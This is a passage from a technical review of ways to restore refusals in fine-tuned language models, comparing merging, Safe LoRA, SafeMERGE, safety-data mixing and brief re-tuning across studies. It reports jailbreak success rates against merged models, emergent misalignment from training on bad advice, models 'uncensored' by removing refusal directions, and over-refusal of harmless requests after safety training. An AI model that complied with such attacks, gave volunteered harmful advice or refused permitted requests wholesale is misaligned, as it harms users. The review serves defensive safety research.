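A developer with harmless data faces less risk. GPT-4.1 models trained to answer the same requests with secure code gave almost no misaligned answers, with or without the cues that the researchers tried. This control makes it unlikely that narrow training alone causes emergent misalignment. Harmless training can still weaken refusals, especially on prompts that resemble the training data, as the maths-style requests show. That problem is milder because the model complies when a user asks for something harmful, instead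 of volunteering harm to someone who asked for help.

A developer should inspect the domain data for bad examples before choosing a repair. The safety test should also include harmful and ordinary requests that copy the data's format, subject and standing instructions. Neither step is a complete solution, because someone who doesn't know what the bad examples have in common is unlikely to guess the cue.

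### Merging has not had the same test

Dubiński and colleagues did not test merging, and no other study appears to have tested merged models for conditional misalignment in the same way. The nearest evidence comes from Zhou and Rodolà's *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026). They took public LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and merged each with a harmless adapter. They asked each question in two versions, one general and one set in the adapter's field. For example, a question from someone who feels bored became one from someone who feels bored while waiting in a bank.

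Merging reduced misaligned answers to general questions more than those to questions in the fine-tuning domain. With Qwen's bad-medical adapter at a merge weight of 0.6, the merged model kept 10% of its misaligned answers to general questions but 37% of those to medical questions. Across four adapters and seven merge weights, the difference was statistically significant in this direction in 22 of 28 cases and in the opposite direction in none. A developer who checked only the general questions would have overestimated the merged model's safety.

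In one control, Zhou and Rodolà scaled down the harmful adapter without adding another, which is equivalent to averaging the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the aligned model it came from. The results were in the same direction, so the warning also applies to this simplest form of merging.

The order in which behaviours disappear also helps explain why merging works after harmless training. When a merge shrinks the adapter, the behaviour it was trained to produce survives better than the side effects. If the training taught medicine and accidentally weakened refusals, merging should tend to restore refusals before it removes the medical skill. If the training taught bad medicine, the bad advice is itself the trained behaviour, so merging is a poor repair unless the merge weight is low enough to remove that behaviour too.

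How much misbehaviour survives a merge depends heavily on the partner adapter. Merging two adapters with the same general misbehaviour preserved 83% to 96% of it at every merge weight tested, but one strongly aligned adapter removed both the general and the field-specific misbehaviour when it made up only 10% of the merge. Zhou and Rodolà left both adapters at their natural size in that merge, whereas in the main experiments they matched the sizes to make the decline easier to measure.

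### Merged models under attack

*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether merged models that refuse fixed prompts also resist users' attempts to get round a refusal. Its single-skill merges are weighted averages of the fine-tuned model and the aligned model. The study counted an answer as harmful only if two safety classifiers both classified it as harmful.

The table shows five aligned models merged with maths fine-tunes at λ = 0.6. The fixed-prompt figures are based on 400 HarmBench requests. The attack figures are based on a random 50 of those requests, so they can easily be off by several points.

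| Model | ASR on fixed prompts: aligned | Fixed prompts: merged | Under attack: merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 10.0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.7% | 22–24% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 14% |

The merged Gemma model was the safest on fixed prompts, yet the attack succeeded on 60% of requests. Llama and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on fixed prompts, but their attack success rates (ASR) differed by more than 45 points under attack. A low ASR on a standard test therefore indicates little about how well a merged model will resist a determined user.

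The attack in the table used a fixed set of public prompts, so it was not strictly adaptive. Qwen2.5-7B was also weaker than Llama against a second attack, which adapted to each model. This attack raised ASR from 10% to 28% for the merged Qwen model and from 6% to 12% for the merged Llama model. But it succeeded on only 4% of requests to the merged Gemma model and 32% of requests to Phi-4-mini, nearly the reverse of the first attack's results. A low failure rate under one attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist others.

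Most of this weakness existed before merging. The attack in the table already succeeded on 76% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B and 64% to Gemma. For Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate rose from 54% before the merge to 70% after it, a difference of eight requests. Merging cannot remove the weakness if the aligned model used in the average has it.

The apparent improvement on fixed prompts for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama is also misleading. Ma and colleagues traced it largely to requests for copyrighted text, where the classifiers had misjudged the answers. The maths training had not measurably reduced either model's safety, so a merge had nothing to repair.

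Mistral-7B did lose safety, and its results on fixed prompts are a useful check on averaging.

| Merge weight λ | 0 (aligned) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 48.3% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

At λ = 0.6, which keeps 60% of the fine-tuning update, the merge recovered only about 1% of the loss. Recovering 81% required lowering λ to 0.2. In Farn and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, refusals often returned while most of the domain gain remained. Mistral's weak original refusals may explain the difference, since a small shift is enough to make a model comply if it was only slightly more likely to refuse.

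### What the proposed repair achieved

Ma and colleagues also tested a repair, SubSafe-Merge, which deletes any part of a fine-tuning update that lies along the directions in the weights that carry refusal. They found those directions by comparing each aligned model with a public copy that had been modified not to refuse. They tested the repair on merges with an "uncensored" model, one deliberately modified not to refuse. The attack figures come from the self-adjusting attack.

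| Model | Fixed prompts: aligned | Merged | Repaired | Under attack: aligned | Merged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 46.0% | 18.2% | 48% | 54% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 30.7% | 18.0% | 22% | 34% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 50% | 68% | 66% |

On fixed prompts, the repair returned all three models to about their original level, and maths scores changed by no more than 2 points. Under attack, it helped Qwen and Llama but not Mistral. Attack success rates below the aligned model's probably do not mean that the repaired models are more resistant than the aligned model, because the attack from the earlier table succeeded on 76% of requests against both the repaired Qwen model and the aligned one.

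SubSafe-Merge is unlikely to help after ordinary domain training. Updates from maths, code, medicine, finance and law had only about 0.1% of their squared size along the refusal directions, so there was almost nothing to delete. An update from harmless Alpaca instructions had 3.4% along those directions and raised Qwen's ASR from 20% to 28%, but ASR was 29% after the repair. Harmless training can evidently weaken refusals through changes elsewhere in the weights, which is a problem for any method that edits only a narrow refusal subspace. The repair also failed on a model uncensored by further training, where ASR fell only from 47% to 45%.

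Ma and colleagues compared the repair with a simplified SafeMERGE that deletes the updates in suspect layers instead of blending in a safe adapter. Both methods did about equally well on fixed prompts, and neither made Qwen more resistant to the attack in the earlier table than its aligned version was. The full SafeMERGE might do better, because its adapter adds new safety training.

The benchmark did not include safety mixing or brief re-tuning. The best evidence that safety data help against jailbreaks comes from tests with fixed prompts, such as Pham and colleagues' results on SALAD-Bench. Those prompts did not change in response to the model, so the results don't show whether safety data would protect Qwen or Gemma from the attacks that succeeded against their merged versions.

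## Whether the repair survives later fine-tuning

A developer may fine-tune a repaired model again to add a second field or update it, and someone who downloads the model may do the same without knowing it was repaired. The repair may not survive later training that includes no protection, but repeating it at every round may gradually make the model lose skills it learned in earlier rounds. Researchers have studied repeated repairs much more than whether a single repair lasts, almost always on models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

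### Further training without protection

No published study appears to have repaired one copy of a domain fine-tuned model by merging and another by brief safety training, then fine-tuned both copies again. In the closest experiments, a model receives safety training and is then fine-tuned on one more task without any measures to preserve its safety.

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained the pre-alignment Llama 2 7B on a safety task and an ability task, in both orders. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements, avoiding stereotyped answers and replying gracefully to complaints about offensive remarks. The ability tasks were science and common-sense questions. Training on the ability task second lowered safety scores by an average of 17.9 points, while training on the safety task second lowered ability scores by an average of 3.8.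 The safety loss was larger in all nine pairings. This favours repairing a model after its domain training, but suggests that the next round of domain training will damage the repair. None of the three safety tasks tested whether the model refuses harmful requests.

Ung and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If later training moves the weights by Δθ, the loss on the earlier task rises by at most about

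½ρ‖Δθ‖²

where ρ measures how sharply that loss curves around the weights the model had learned. The curvature was much greater for two of the three safety tasks than for the ability tasks. Smaller later updates should therefore do less damage, and a lower learning rate in the second run did reduce forgetting.

ASR measured straight after safety training does not show how long the safety will last. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, trained two copies of the pre-alignment Llama-2-7B on human preferences, one with 22,500 examples and the other with 65,600. Both had an ASR of zero on 100 AdvBench requests. After unprotected training on GSM8K's school maths problems, the ASR was 47% for the model with the smaller preference set and 11% for the one with the larger set. In the same test on Mistral-7B, however, the model with more safety data ended with the higher ASR, 22% compared with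 12%.

How much safety a model keeps also depends heavily on the next task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests with helpful answers, and then fine-tuned it on other tasks without protecting its safety training. Its average attack success rate on three test sets was 66.0% after training on GSM8K, 46.4% after Python training and 6.2% after training to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

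These results are discouraging for brief safety re-tuning, which uses far fewer examples, but they don't test it directly because all these models started without alignment. Re-tuning on a single example probably reactivates refusals that the original alignment taught, so whether the repair survives later fine-tuning may depend more on that alignment than on the example.

The argument that merging's repair won't last is so far only theoretical. In the earlier invented example, averaging left the refusing token ahead by only 1 unit of log-probability, compared with 4 in the aligned model. If later fine-tuning shifted both models 2 units toward compliance, the merged model would comply and the aligned model would still refuse. A developer who picks the largest λ that passes a safety test chooses the model with the smallest margin among those that pass. Re-tuning could leave an equally small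 margin if it stopped as soon as the refusals returned.

### Strengthening the model beforehand

Perin and colleagues try to increase this margin before anyone else trains the model. Averaging moves a fine-tune back towards the aligned model, whereas their method, LoX, moves the aligned model further in the direction that alignment took it:

W_LoX = W_aligned + α · Proj_k(W_aligned − W_base)

Proj_k keeps only the k strongest directions of the alignment change. The experiments with the better-trained Llama model used k = 6 and α = 1.25. They also tested safety mixing, with safety examples making up 2.5% of the later training run. The table gives ASR after that run.

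| Later training data | No protection | LoX beforehand | Safety mixing in the later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% | 4% |

Maths accuracy after GSM8K training was 37.1% without protection, 36.5% with LoX and 36.3% with mixing. Mixing was at least as safe in every case, but it requires control over the later training. LoX protects a model that someone else will train, provided the original alignment was strong. On the Llama model with less safety training, it reduced ASR after training on Alpaca only from 69% to 56%, and on the better-trained Mistral model only from 69% to 66%. It also gave no benefit on GSM8K at the highest learning rate tested. A developer could apply the same extrapolation to a repaired domain fine-tune, but nobody has tested that use.

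### The missing experiment

To test durability directly, researchers would start with one aligned model and one domain fine-tune of it. They would repair separate copies of the fine-tuned model by averaging, by brief re-tuning, and with a safety adapter like SafeMERGE's, adjusting each repair until the copies had about the same ASR and over-refusal. Otherwise, the experiment would mostly measure which repair was stronger at the start. They would then fine-tune every copy on a second harmless domain, using identical data and settings and several random seeds.

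The aligned model should go through the same second training run as a control, since it would lose safety too. Measuring ASR at several points in the run and at more than one learning rate would show which repair fails first. The researchers would also need scores for both domains, because a repair could last simply by making the model harder to train.

### Three tasks in six orders

The evidence is better for developers who control every fine-tuning round and can protect the model each time. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) taught Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct three tasks in succession: writing Python code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples and its own rank-16 LoRA adapter, which they merged into the model at full strength before starting the next task. They ran the tasks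 in all six possible orders and measured ASR on 240 non-copyright HarmBench requests.

Without protection, every sequence produced a model less safe than the original. Mean ASR rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The final rate depended strongly on the order of the tasks, ranging from 57.9% to 76.2% for Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% for Llama. The table groups the results by the last task, averaging the two orders that ended with it.

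| Last task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| German summaries | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Python code | 62.5% | 22.1% |

Training on code last sometimes reversed part of the damage. In one order, Mistral's ASR fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the final round. But a task's effect depended on what came before it. Science questions raised Llama's ASR by less than 5 points when they came first, and by 13 and 22 points when they came last. Testing each dataset separately on the original model can therefore badly underestimate the damage that dataset does later in a sequence.

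Repeated rounds of fine-tuning in a single field can also weaken safety. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split 5,000 code examples across three successive rounds, ASR rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. One round on 5,000 code examples, with the same total number of training steps, raised it by 7.1 points for Mistral and 24.6 for Llama. Several small updates may therefore be worse than one large one for some models, although each experiment was run only once.

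Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, found that task order mattered much less. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in all six possible orders, and its safety score fell from 91.4 to between 40.5 and 44.9 each time. The score averages refusals with tests of truthfulness and social bias, so it could hide differences in refusals alone. Their tasks were also all in English.

### Teaching refusals or preserving the original's behaviour

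In the protected runs, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 safety examples to every task. Of these, 350 paired harmful requests with refusals, and 150 paired harmless requests written like jailbreaks with helpful answers. The training objective was

L = L_task + β · L_answers + α · L_match

L_answers is the usual loss for imitating the supplied answers. L_match is the average squared difference between the model's raw scores for each possible next token and the original model's, measured on the same 500 examples. The researchers tested three versions: supervised safety examples (β = 1, α = 0), output matching (β = 0, α = 1) and both together (β = α = 1). The table gives averages over three of the six orders.

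| Model and protection | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Supervised examples | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Output matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| No protection | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Supervised examples | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
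| Output matching | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Training on supervised examples almost eliminated harmful answers, but the resulting Mistral model refused two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Output matching kept both models close to their originals, so Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard. Like averaging with the original model, output matching therefore preserves whatever level of safety that model had, good or bad.

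Using both objectives worked well for Llama, with ASR nearly as low as with supervised examples alone and less than half as much over-refusal on XSTest. Mistral trained with both objectives still refused 60.5% of OR-Bench-Hard requests. Mean ASR with both objectives over all six orders was 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama, so this protection worked regardless of order.

Protection barely affected task scores. Mistral's average code score, which measures similarity to a reference answer, rose from 9.8 to between 53.2 and 54.1 with or without it. Scores on earlier tasks later fell by an average of at most 2.3 points without protection and at most 1.2 points with it. This is good evidence that developers can repeat safety mixing without losing domain skills, at least for three rounds. The supervised Mistral model would therefore have looked like a complete success if judged only by ASR and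 task scores.

The large fall in Mistral's ASR is surprising because the researchers had kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused, and DataRx argues that a model learns little from such requests. The model saw each example nine times over the three tasks, which may have made up for this.

A more balanced set of examples reduced over-refusal somewhat. With 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests, Mistral's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in another, while ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. Both refusal rates are still far above the original model's 13.0%, so changing the balance does not fix over-refusal by itself.

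The main contrast held for three random seeds in one order, and in a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B. Supervised examples lowered Gemma's ASR from 2.1% to 1.2% but raised its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 79.0% to 91.6%. For a model already this safe, output matching is probably the better choice.

Supervised examples may also limit which repairs will work later. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado located the refusal direction in each final model. This direction is the main difference between the model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing it while the model ran eliminated 71% of refusals in the Llama model trained by output matching, but only 6% in the one trained on supervised examples. The supervised model's refusals evidently no longer depended much on that direction, so a method that strengthens the aligned model's refusal direction, such as the Safety Direction Adapter, might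 do little to restore its safety. The researchers examined only one layer, however, and another direction could still have been important.

### Safe LoRA applied to a sequence

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also applied Safe LoRA, which projects updates that seem to conflict with alignment, to the adapters from the unprotected runs. With a threshold of τ = 0.5, Llama's mean ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, while its refusals of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. They describe this as a trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but Llama refused 72.4% of those requests before fine-tuning, and both measures moved slightly more than halfway back to their original levels. Safe LoRA seems to have partly undone the fine-tuning, as averaging would, without creating a new tendency to refuse.

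The same threshold didn't lower Mistral's mean ASR, which was 72.4% with Safe LoRA and 69.6% without it. The researchers then varied the threshold in one order, where the unprotected model had an ASR of 76.2%.

| Threshold τ | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% |
| 1.0 | 50.4% |

At τ = 1.0, Safe LoRA projects every update, and ASR returned to about the original model's 52.1%. Without task scores, we cannot tell whether this was a successful repair or whether the projection removed most of what the model had learned. The researchers also did not tune the threshold for each model, so the results do not show the best Safe LoRA can do.

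The researchers finished all three rounds of training before projecting any adapter, so they did not test repeated repair. Each later adapter had learned to work with unprojected earlier ones, whereas a developer who projected after each round would train the next adapter on the repaired model and could get a different result.

### What repeated averaging does to earlier tasks

Nobody appears to have tested plain averaging over several rounds, but its effect on the weights is easy to derive. Let θ₀ be the original aligned model and Δₜ the update from training in round t. Suppose that the developer averages with the original after every round:

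θₜ = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λ(θₜ₋₁ + Δₜ)

Subtracting θ₀ from both sides gives the total change from the original:

θₜ − θ₀ = λ(θₜ₋₁ − θ₀) + λΔₜ

Every merge multiplies all the earlier changes by λ again. After k rounds,

θₖ − θ₀ = λᵏΔ₁ + λᵏ⁻¹Δ₂ + … + λΔₖ

With λ = 0.7, the model keeps 0.7³ = 0.34 of the first task's update after three rounds and 0.17 after five.

The developer can instead average with the previous repaired checkpoint:

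θₜ = (1 − λ)θₜ₋₁ + λ(θₜ₋₁ + Δₜ) = θₜ₋₁ + λΔₜ

This shrinks each update only once. The table compares the shares that remain after three rounds at λ = 0.7.

| Model used in each merge | First update | Second update | Third update | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original aligned model | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 1.53 |
| Previous repaired checkpoint | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.10 |

Averaging with the previous checkpoint preserves more of the early tasks, but it also lets safety damage accumulate. Suppose each round shifts the model 2.5 units towards complying, and the original favours refusal by 4 units. Merging with the previous checkpoint leaves total shifts of 1.75, 3.5 and 5.25 units after the first three rounds, so the model starts to comply in the third. Merging with the original leaves shifts of 1.75, 2.98 and 3.83 units, so the model starts to comply only in the fourth round, when the shift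 reaches 4.43. With more rounds, this shift would approach 2.5 × λ/(1 − λ) = 5.83 units, whereas the shift from merging with the previous checkpoint has no such limit.

These shares don't predict task scores. Farn and colleagues found that a domain skill can survive a single merge almost intact, so keeping 34% of an update may preserve much more than 34% of the gain. It may also preserve less, because later training can interfere with what remains. Raising λ protects the early tasks but weakens the repair. To keep 70% of the first update after three rounds, the developer would need λ = 0.89, which would also keep 89% of the latest update, including any damage it did to refusals.

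Merging with the original model also weakens any safety training added after it. If a developer has used safety data to make the model safer than the original, that improvement will fade along with performance on the early tasks, unless the developer averages with the safer checkpoint instead.

Storing every adapter separately would give the developer more control. They could build the model as θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + λ₃Δ₃ and choose each λ by testing the result. As in the Safe LoRA experiment, the later adapters would be applied to weights that differ from those they were trained on. If users don't need all the skills in one model, starting each fine-tune from the original aligned model is simpler and avoids the accumulation.

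### Merging methods and safety data over several rounds

Guo and colleagues compared methods applied at every round of medical, legal and code training. Safety mixing added BeaverTails examples equal to 10% of each domain's data. Their own method, SafeAnchor, identifies the adapter directions that matter most for safe answers and largely removes them from each domain update. It then briefly re-tunes the model if a safety check fails. The table gives averages over five seeds, and higher is better for both scores.

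| Protection at each round | Llama-2: safety | Llama-2: domains | Mistral: safety | Mistral: domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 | 88.7 | 40.5 |
| None | 43.6 | 62.7 | 39.2 | 65.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| Safety mixing | 64.8 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 82.6 | 63.8 |

On both models, mixing prevented 44% of the safety loss and kept over 90% of the domain gain, while Safe LoRA prevented 37% of the loss and kept 80% of the gain. Neither method stopped the decline; over five domains, the safety score with mixing fell from 91.4 to 82.5, 73.8, 64.8, 57.2 and finally 50.9.

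This conflicts with the results of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, whose supervised examples made up a similar share of the data and left both models much safer than the originals. The content of the examples probably explains much of the difference. Many of the safe answers in BeaverTails are not refusals, and refusal examples are unlikely to improve results on the truthfulness and bias tests in the SafeAnchor score. The SafeAnchor figures also need some caution because the paper lists the same domain score, 61.4, after one, two and three rounds, although that score covers all three fields.

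In a comparison with only one later task, Alssum and colleagues also found safety data more effective than merging. They tested MagMax, which keeps the larger of each weight's changes after safety training and after the later task. On Llama-2-7B, MagMax lowered ASR after GSM8K training from 66.0% to 16.0%, while output matching on 250 stored safety examples lowered it to 0.5%. Maths scores were similar, at 22.8% and 22.0%, compared with 24.8% without protection. After Python training, output matching gave a lower ASR than MagMax (0.5% against 9.3%) and a higher coding score (18.9% against 14.6%).

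Matching produced such a low ASR here because the reference model had already been trained on 10,000 safety examples. The original Mistral was a much less safe reference. A developer with a weakly aligned model should therefore repair it first, then use the repaired version as the reference in later rounds.

Alssum and colleagues also tested a form of matching that needs no stored safety data. It penalises changes in the model's final internal state on the domain examples. ASR stayed at or below 4.3% on all three tasks, and the maths score fell to 20.4%. But ASR reached 55.6% when harmful examples made up a fifth of the training data, so the method suits only developers who trust their data.

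A reusable safety adapter would be convenient for repeated rounds of fine-tuning, because the developer would only have to merge it again after each one. Djuhera and colleagues reused theirs only on separate fine-tunes, not on successive rounds. Measurements in the SafeAnchor study suggest that such an adapter would become outdated slowly. After three rounds, the directions most important for safety had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with those in the original model. Still, the final safety score was 5.1 points lower when the researchers did not update these directions after each round.

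Re-tuning only when a test shows a problem may be more efficient than protecting safety in every round. SafeAnchor checks refusals on 200 HarmBench prompts after each domain, and re-tunes for 200 steps on safety and domain data if the refusal rate falls below 95% of its original level. This happened after three of 15 rounds. Each time, about five minutes of training restored the rate to above the threshold and lowered the domain score by about 0.3 points. Extending the run to 800 steps added only 0.3 points of safety and lowered the domain score by a further 1.1 points.

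These were small repairs, because SafeAnchor's other safeguards had already prevented most of the damage. The same schedule might not be enough for a model trained without such safeguards between checks. In a harsher test, Zhang and colleagues alternated deliberately harmful training with safety re-tuning. Over successive rounds, safety became harder to restore and the model's general ability declined.

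## What each repair costs, and how a developer can choose

A merge takes seconds of arithmetic, and re-tuning on one example takes about a minute of GPU time. Most developers will spend more effort obtaining the models and data a repair requires and then testing the result. The table compares the main options.

| Repair | Models needed | Data needed | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Domain fine-tune and aligned model | None for the merge itself | Seconds to minutes for each λ |
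| Safe LoRA | The same two, plus the pre-alignment base model | None for the projection itself | Seconds to minutes for each threshold |
| SafeMERGE | The same three, plus a safe adapter | 100 to 2,500 safety examples, used once | One short training run, then seconds for each setting |
| Safety mixing | Aligned model | All the domain data, plus 100 to 2,500 safety examples | A longer domain run, or a complete new one if the model is finished |
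| Brief re-tuning | Domain fine-tune | From one to several hundred safety examples | About a minute for one example |

### Computing time

Seth and colleagues timed three methods on a medical model with 3 billion parameters. Adding a safety vector by task arithmetic took 2.9 seconds, SafeMERGE took 4.3 and RESTA took 16.6. Djuhera and colleagues point out that SafeMERGE can run entirely on a CPU because merging needs no gradients.

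These times exclude the training needed to make the safety vector or adapter. To find the safest adapter, Djuhera and colleagues trained one on each of four dataset sizes, with ten passes over each dataset. They processed 41,000 training examples in total, nearly as many as the roughly 45,000 in their GSM8K fine-tuning. A first SafeMERGE repair can therefore need almost as much training as the fine-tuning it follows. The 1,000-example adapter was at or near the best for all four models. A developer who trains only that one processes 10,000 examples and can reuse the adapter later.

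Merging also needs less specialised hardware than training. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight takes 16 gigabytes, so averaging two models means reading 32 gigabytes of files, and SafeMERGE's projection means reading 48. An ordinary computer can process these files one layer at a time. Training every weight of that model with a standard optimiser takes about 128 gigabytes of GPU memory, or 16 bytes per weight, although training a LoRA adapter takes far less.

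Safety mixing adds proportionally more training time when the domain dataset is small. Adding 2,500 safety examples lengthened the GSM8K run by roughly a third, but the PubMedQA run by only about 1%. If the developer has already fine-tuned the model, they have to repeat the whole run with the safety examples included, and every change to the mixture requires another full run.

Re-tuning avoids this. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues report that repairing Llama-2-7B-Chat with one example added 0.02 GPU hours (72 seconds) to ordinary fine-tuning. The seven rival defences added between 0.04 and 2.45 GPU hours. The slowest, STAR-DSS, was the only one to restore as much safety. Copying back aligned weights isn't always quick either. DirectionAlign, which first uses a separate set of calibration examples to work out which weights to reset, added 1.33 GPU hours.

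The 0.02 hours probably does not include the search for the best example. The paper also gives 0.01 hours for GPT-4.1, but that figure must be an estimate, because OpenAI's customers cannot see how long its hardware runs.

### Testing can cost more than the repair

If a developer tries n versions of a repair, the total computing time is

training + n × (time to build one version + time to test it)

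For merging, n is the number of merge weights or thresholds. Seth and colleagues' test suite has 4,015 harmful requests in seven sets, plus the 1,320 harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, so each version of the model has to generate 5,335 answers.

As a rough estimate, suppose answers average 300 tokens and one GPU generates 2,000 tokens per second by handling many requests at once. The answers then total 1.6 million tokens and take 13 minutes to generate. If the judge models need another 7 minutes, a full safety test takes 20 minutes. The table applies this 20-minute figure to four plans, using the published repair times.

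| Plan | Building the repaired models | Testing them |
|---|---|---|
| Re-tuning on one example | 72 seconds | 20 minutes |
| SafeMERGE with one fixed setting | 4 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Averaging with nine values of λ | 26 seconds | 3 hours |
| SafeMERGE with four thresholds and four merge weights | 69 seconds | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The estimate assumes that averaging takes as long as task arithmetic and that the safe adapter already exists. Different hardware would change every figure, but testing would still take far longer than the repair. Tests of domain performance and general ability add more time. Zhang and colleagues repaired each SQL model with about ten small weight updates, then tested it on 850 harmful requests, 1,571 database questions, 14,079 MMLU questions and 80 MT-Bench conversations.

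Developers can save most of this time by testing in two stages. The first stage tests each of nine values of λ on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, which requires 3,600 answers. The second runs the full suite on the best candidate, bringing the total to 8,935 answers, compared with 48,015 for testing all nine values in full. This cuts the time from three hours to about 34 minutes. The short test can rule out bad settings but cannot distinguish between close ones, because the standard error is about 2 points with 200 requests and an ASR near 10%.

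Expert review against a hospital's or a lender's own rules may cost more than any of the computing. If a clinician spends one minute on each of 200 answers, reviewing one version takes more than three hours. It makes sense to save this review for the one or two versions that pass the automated tests.

### Access comes first

Many developers cannot use every repair, whatever it costs. The table shows what each level of access allows.

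| What the developer has | Merging | Safety data |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuning service, but no weights | Not possible | Mixing into the uploaded data, or a second training job |
| The fine-tuned weights only | Not possible | Brief re-tuning |
| The fine-tuned weights and the aligned model | Averaging | Brief re-tuning |
| Both of those and the pre-alignment base model | Averaging, Safe LoRA, or SafeMERGE with a safe adapter | Brief re-tuning |
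| The aligned model, the domain data and control of training | Averaging after training, and the other methods if the base model is available | Mixing, or re-tuning that includes domain examples |
| Permission to run the model but not change it | Not possible | Not possible |

A fine-tuning service may set its own limits, such as OpenAI's minimum of ten examples. Re-tuning is also possible only if the service allows a second job on a model it has already fine-tuned.

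A developer who lacks the base model can use a substitute to build the projection. For Qwen-2, Djuhera and colleagues also built it with a model trained on 500 safety examples in place of the base model. Most of the projections stayed the same, although the threshold needed rescaling. But this requires safety data, and the developer could simply use the same 500 examples for re-tuning.

Someone who can run a model but not change its weights can still steer its internal state. A customer who can only send text to a remote service cannot do this and has to rely on filters for requests and answers.

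### The SafeTune intervention guide

Seth and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into an intervention guide for users of their SafeTune library. The developer first measures the model's refusal rate and its general and domain abilities. The other inputs are access to training, weights and reference models, any calibration data, and the computing budget. The guide then suggests where to start:

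- **The developer controls training.** Repeat the domain fine-tuning from the aligned model with a method that protects safety, such as gradient surgery. This takes hours and requires the domain data.
- **The weights are locked.** Use steering, together with filters on what goes into and comes out of the model.
- **The developer can edit the finished model and has compatible reference models.** Start with weight arithmetic, which takes seconds. If the result does not meet the developer's requirements, try Safe LoRA or negative preference optimisation (NPO).

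The developer runs the same tests after each attempt and stops when a model passes on both refusals and ability. NPO takes more work than the other options for finished models because it needs a training run and two datasets, one of harmful answers to suppress and one of useful answers to keep. A developer who can't describe the harm in advance can't build the dataset of harmful answers.

Starting with the feasible repair that needs the least compute is sensible when a failed attempt takes only seconds of arithmetic and a short test. But the guide needs two additions before developers can use it to choose between merging and safety data, because the library's list of representative methods omits plain safety mixing and re-tuning on one example. Mixing belongs in the first branch as a simpler alternative to gradient surgery. Re-tuning belongs in the third, alongside weight arithmetic, because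 it needs almost as little compute and doesn't require a reference model.

Which repair a developer tries first should also depend on how much safety the model has lost, because weight arithmetic restored less safety than further training did when the loss was large. A developer whose model's refusal rate has fallen by 50 points could reasonably begin with further training.

Seth and colleagues describe the guide as practical advice, not a validated policy. They derived it from models they had fine-tuned themselves with LoRA for one pass over the data, and they have not tested it on downloaded models with an unknown training history. The library's licence allows free use for research, evaluation, education and audit but not for commercial purposes, so a company may need to buy a licence or write its own version of the chosen method.

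### The medical case

Training Llama-3.2-3B on patient consultations cut its HarmBench refusal rate by 29.5 points, to 57.5%, but lowered its medical exam score by only 1.9 points. A developer who tested only medical knowledge would have had little reason to suspect a safety problem.

Seth and colleagues had the consultations and had run the training themselves, so they could have followed the guide's first branch. Instead, they treated the model as finished and followed the third branch, as a developer would to avoid another training run. They could edit the weights and had access to the reference models, so they started with weight arithmetic.

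Task arithmetic at full strength damaged the model. The researchers then calibrated three methods separately and chose SafeMERGE. With it, the model refused 72.0% of HarmBench prompts and 92.0% of AdvBench prompts, and its medical score was 53.1%.

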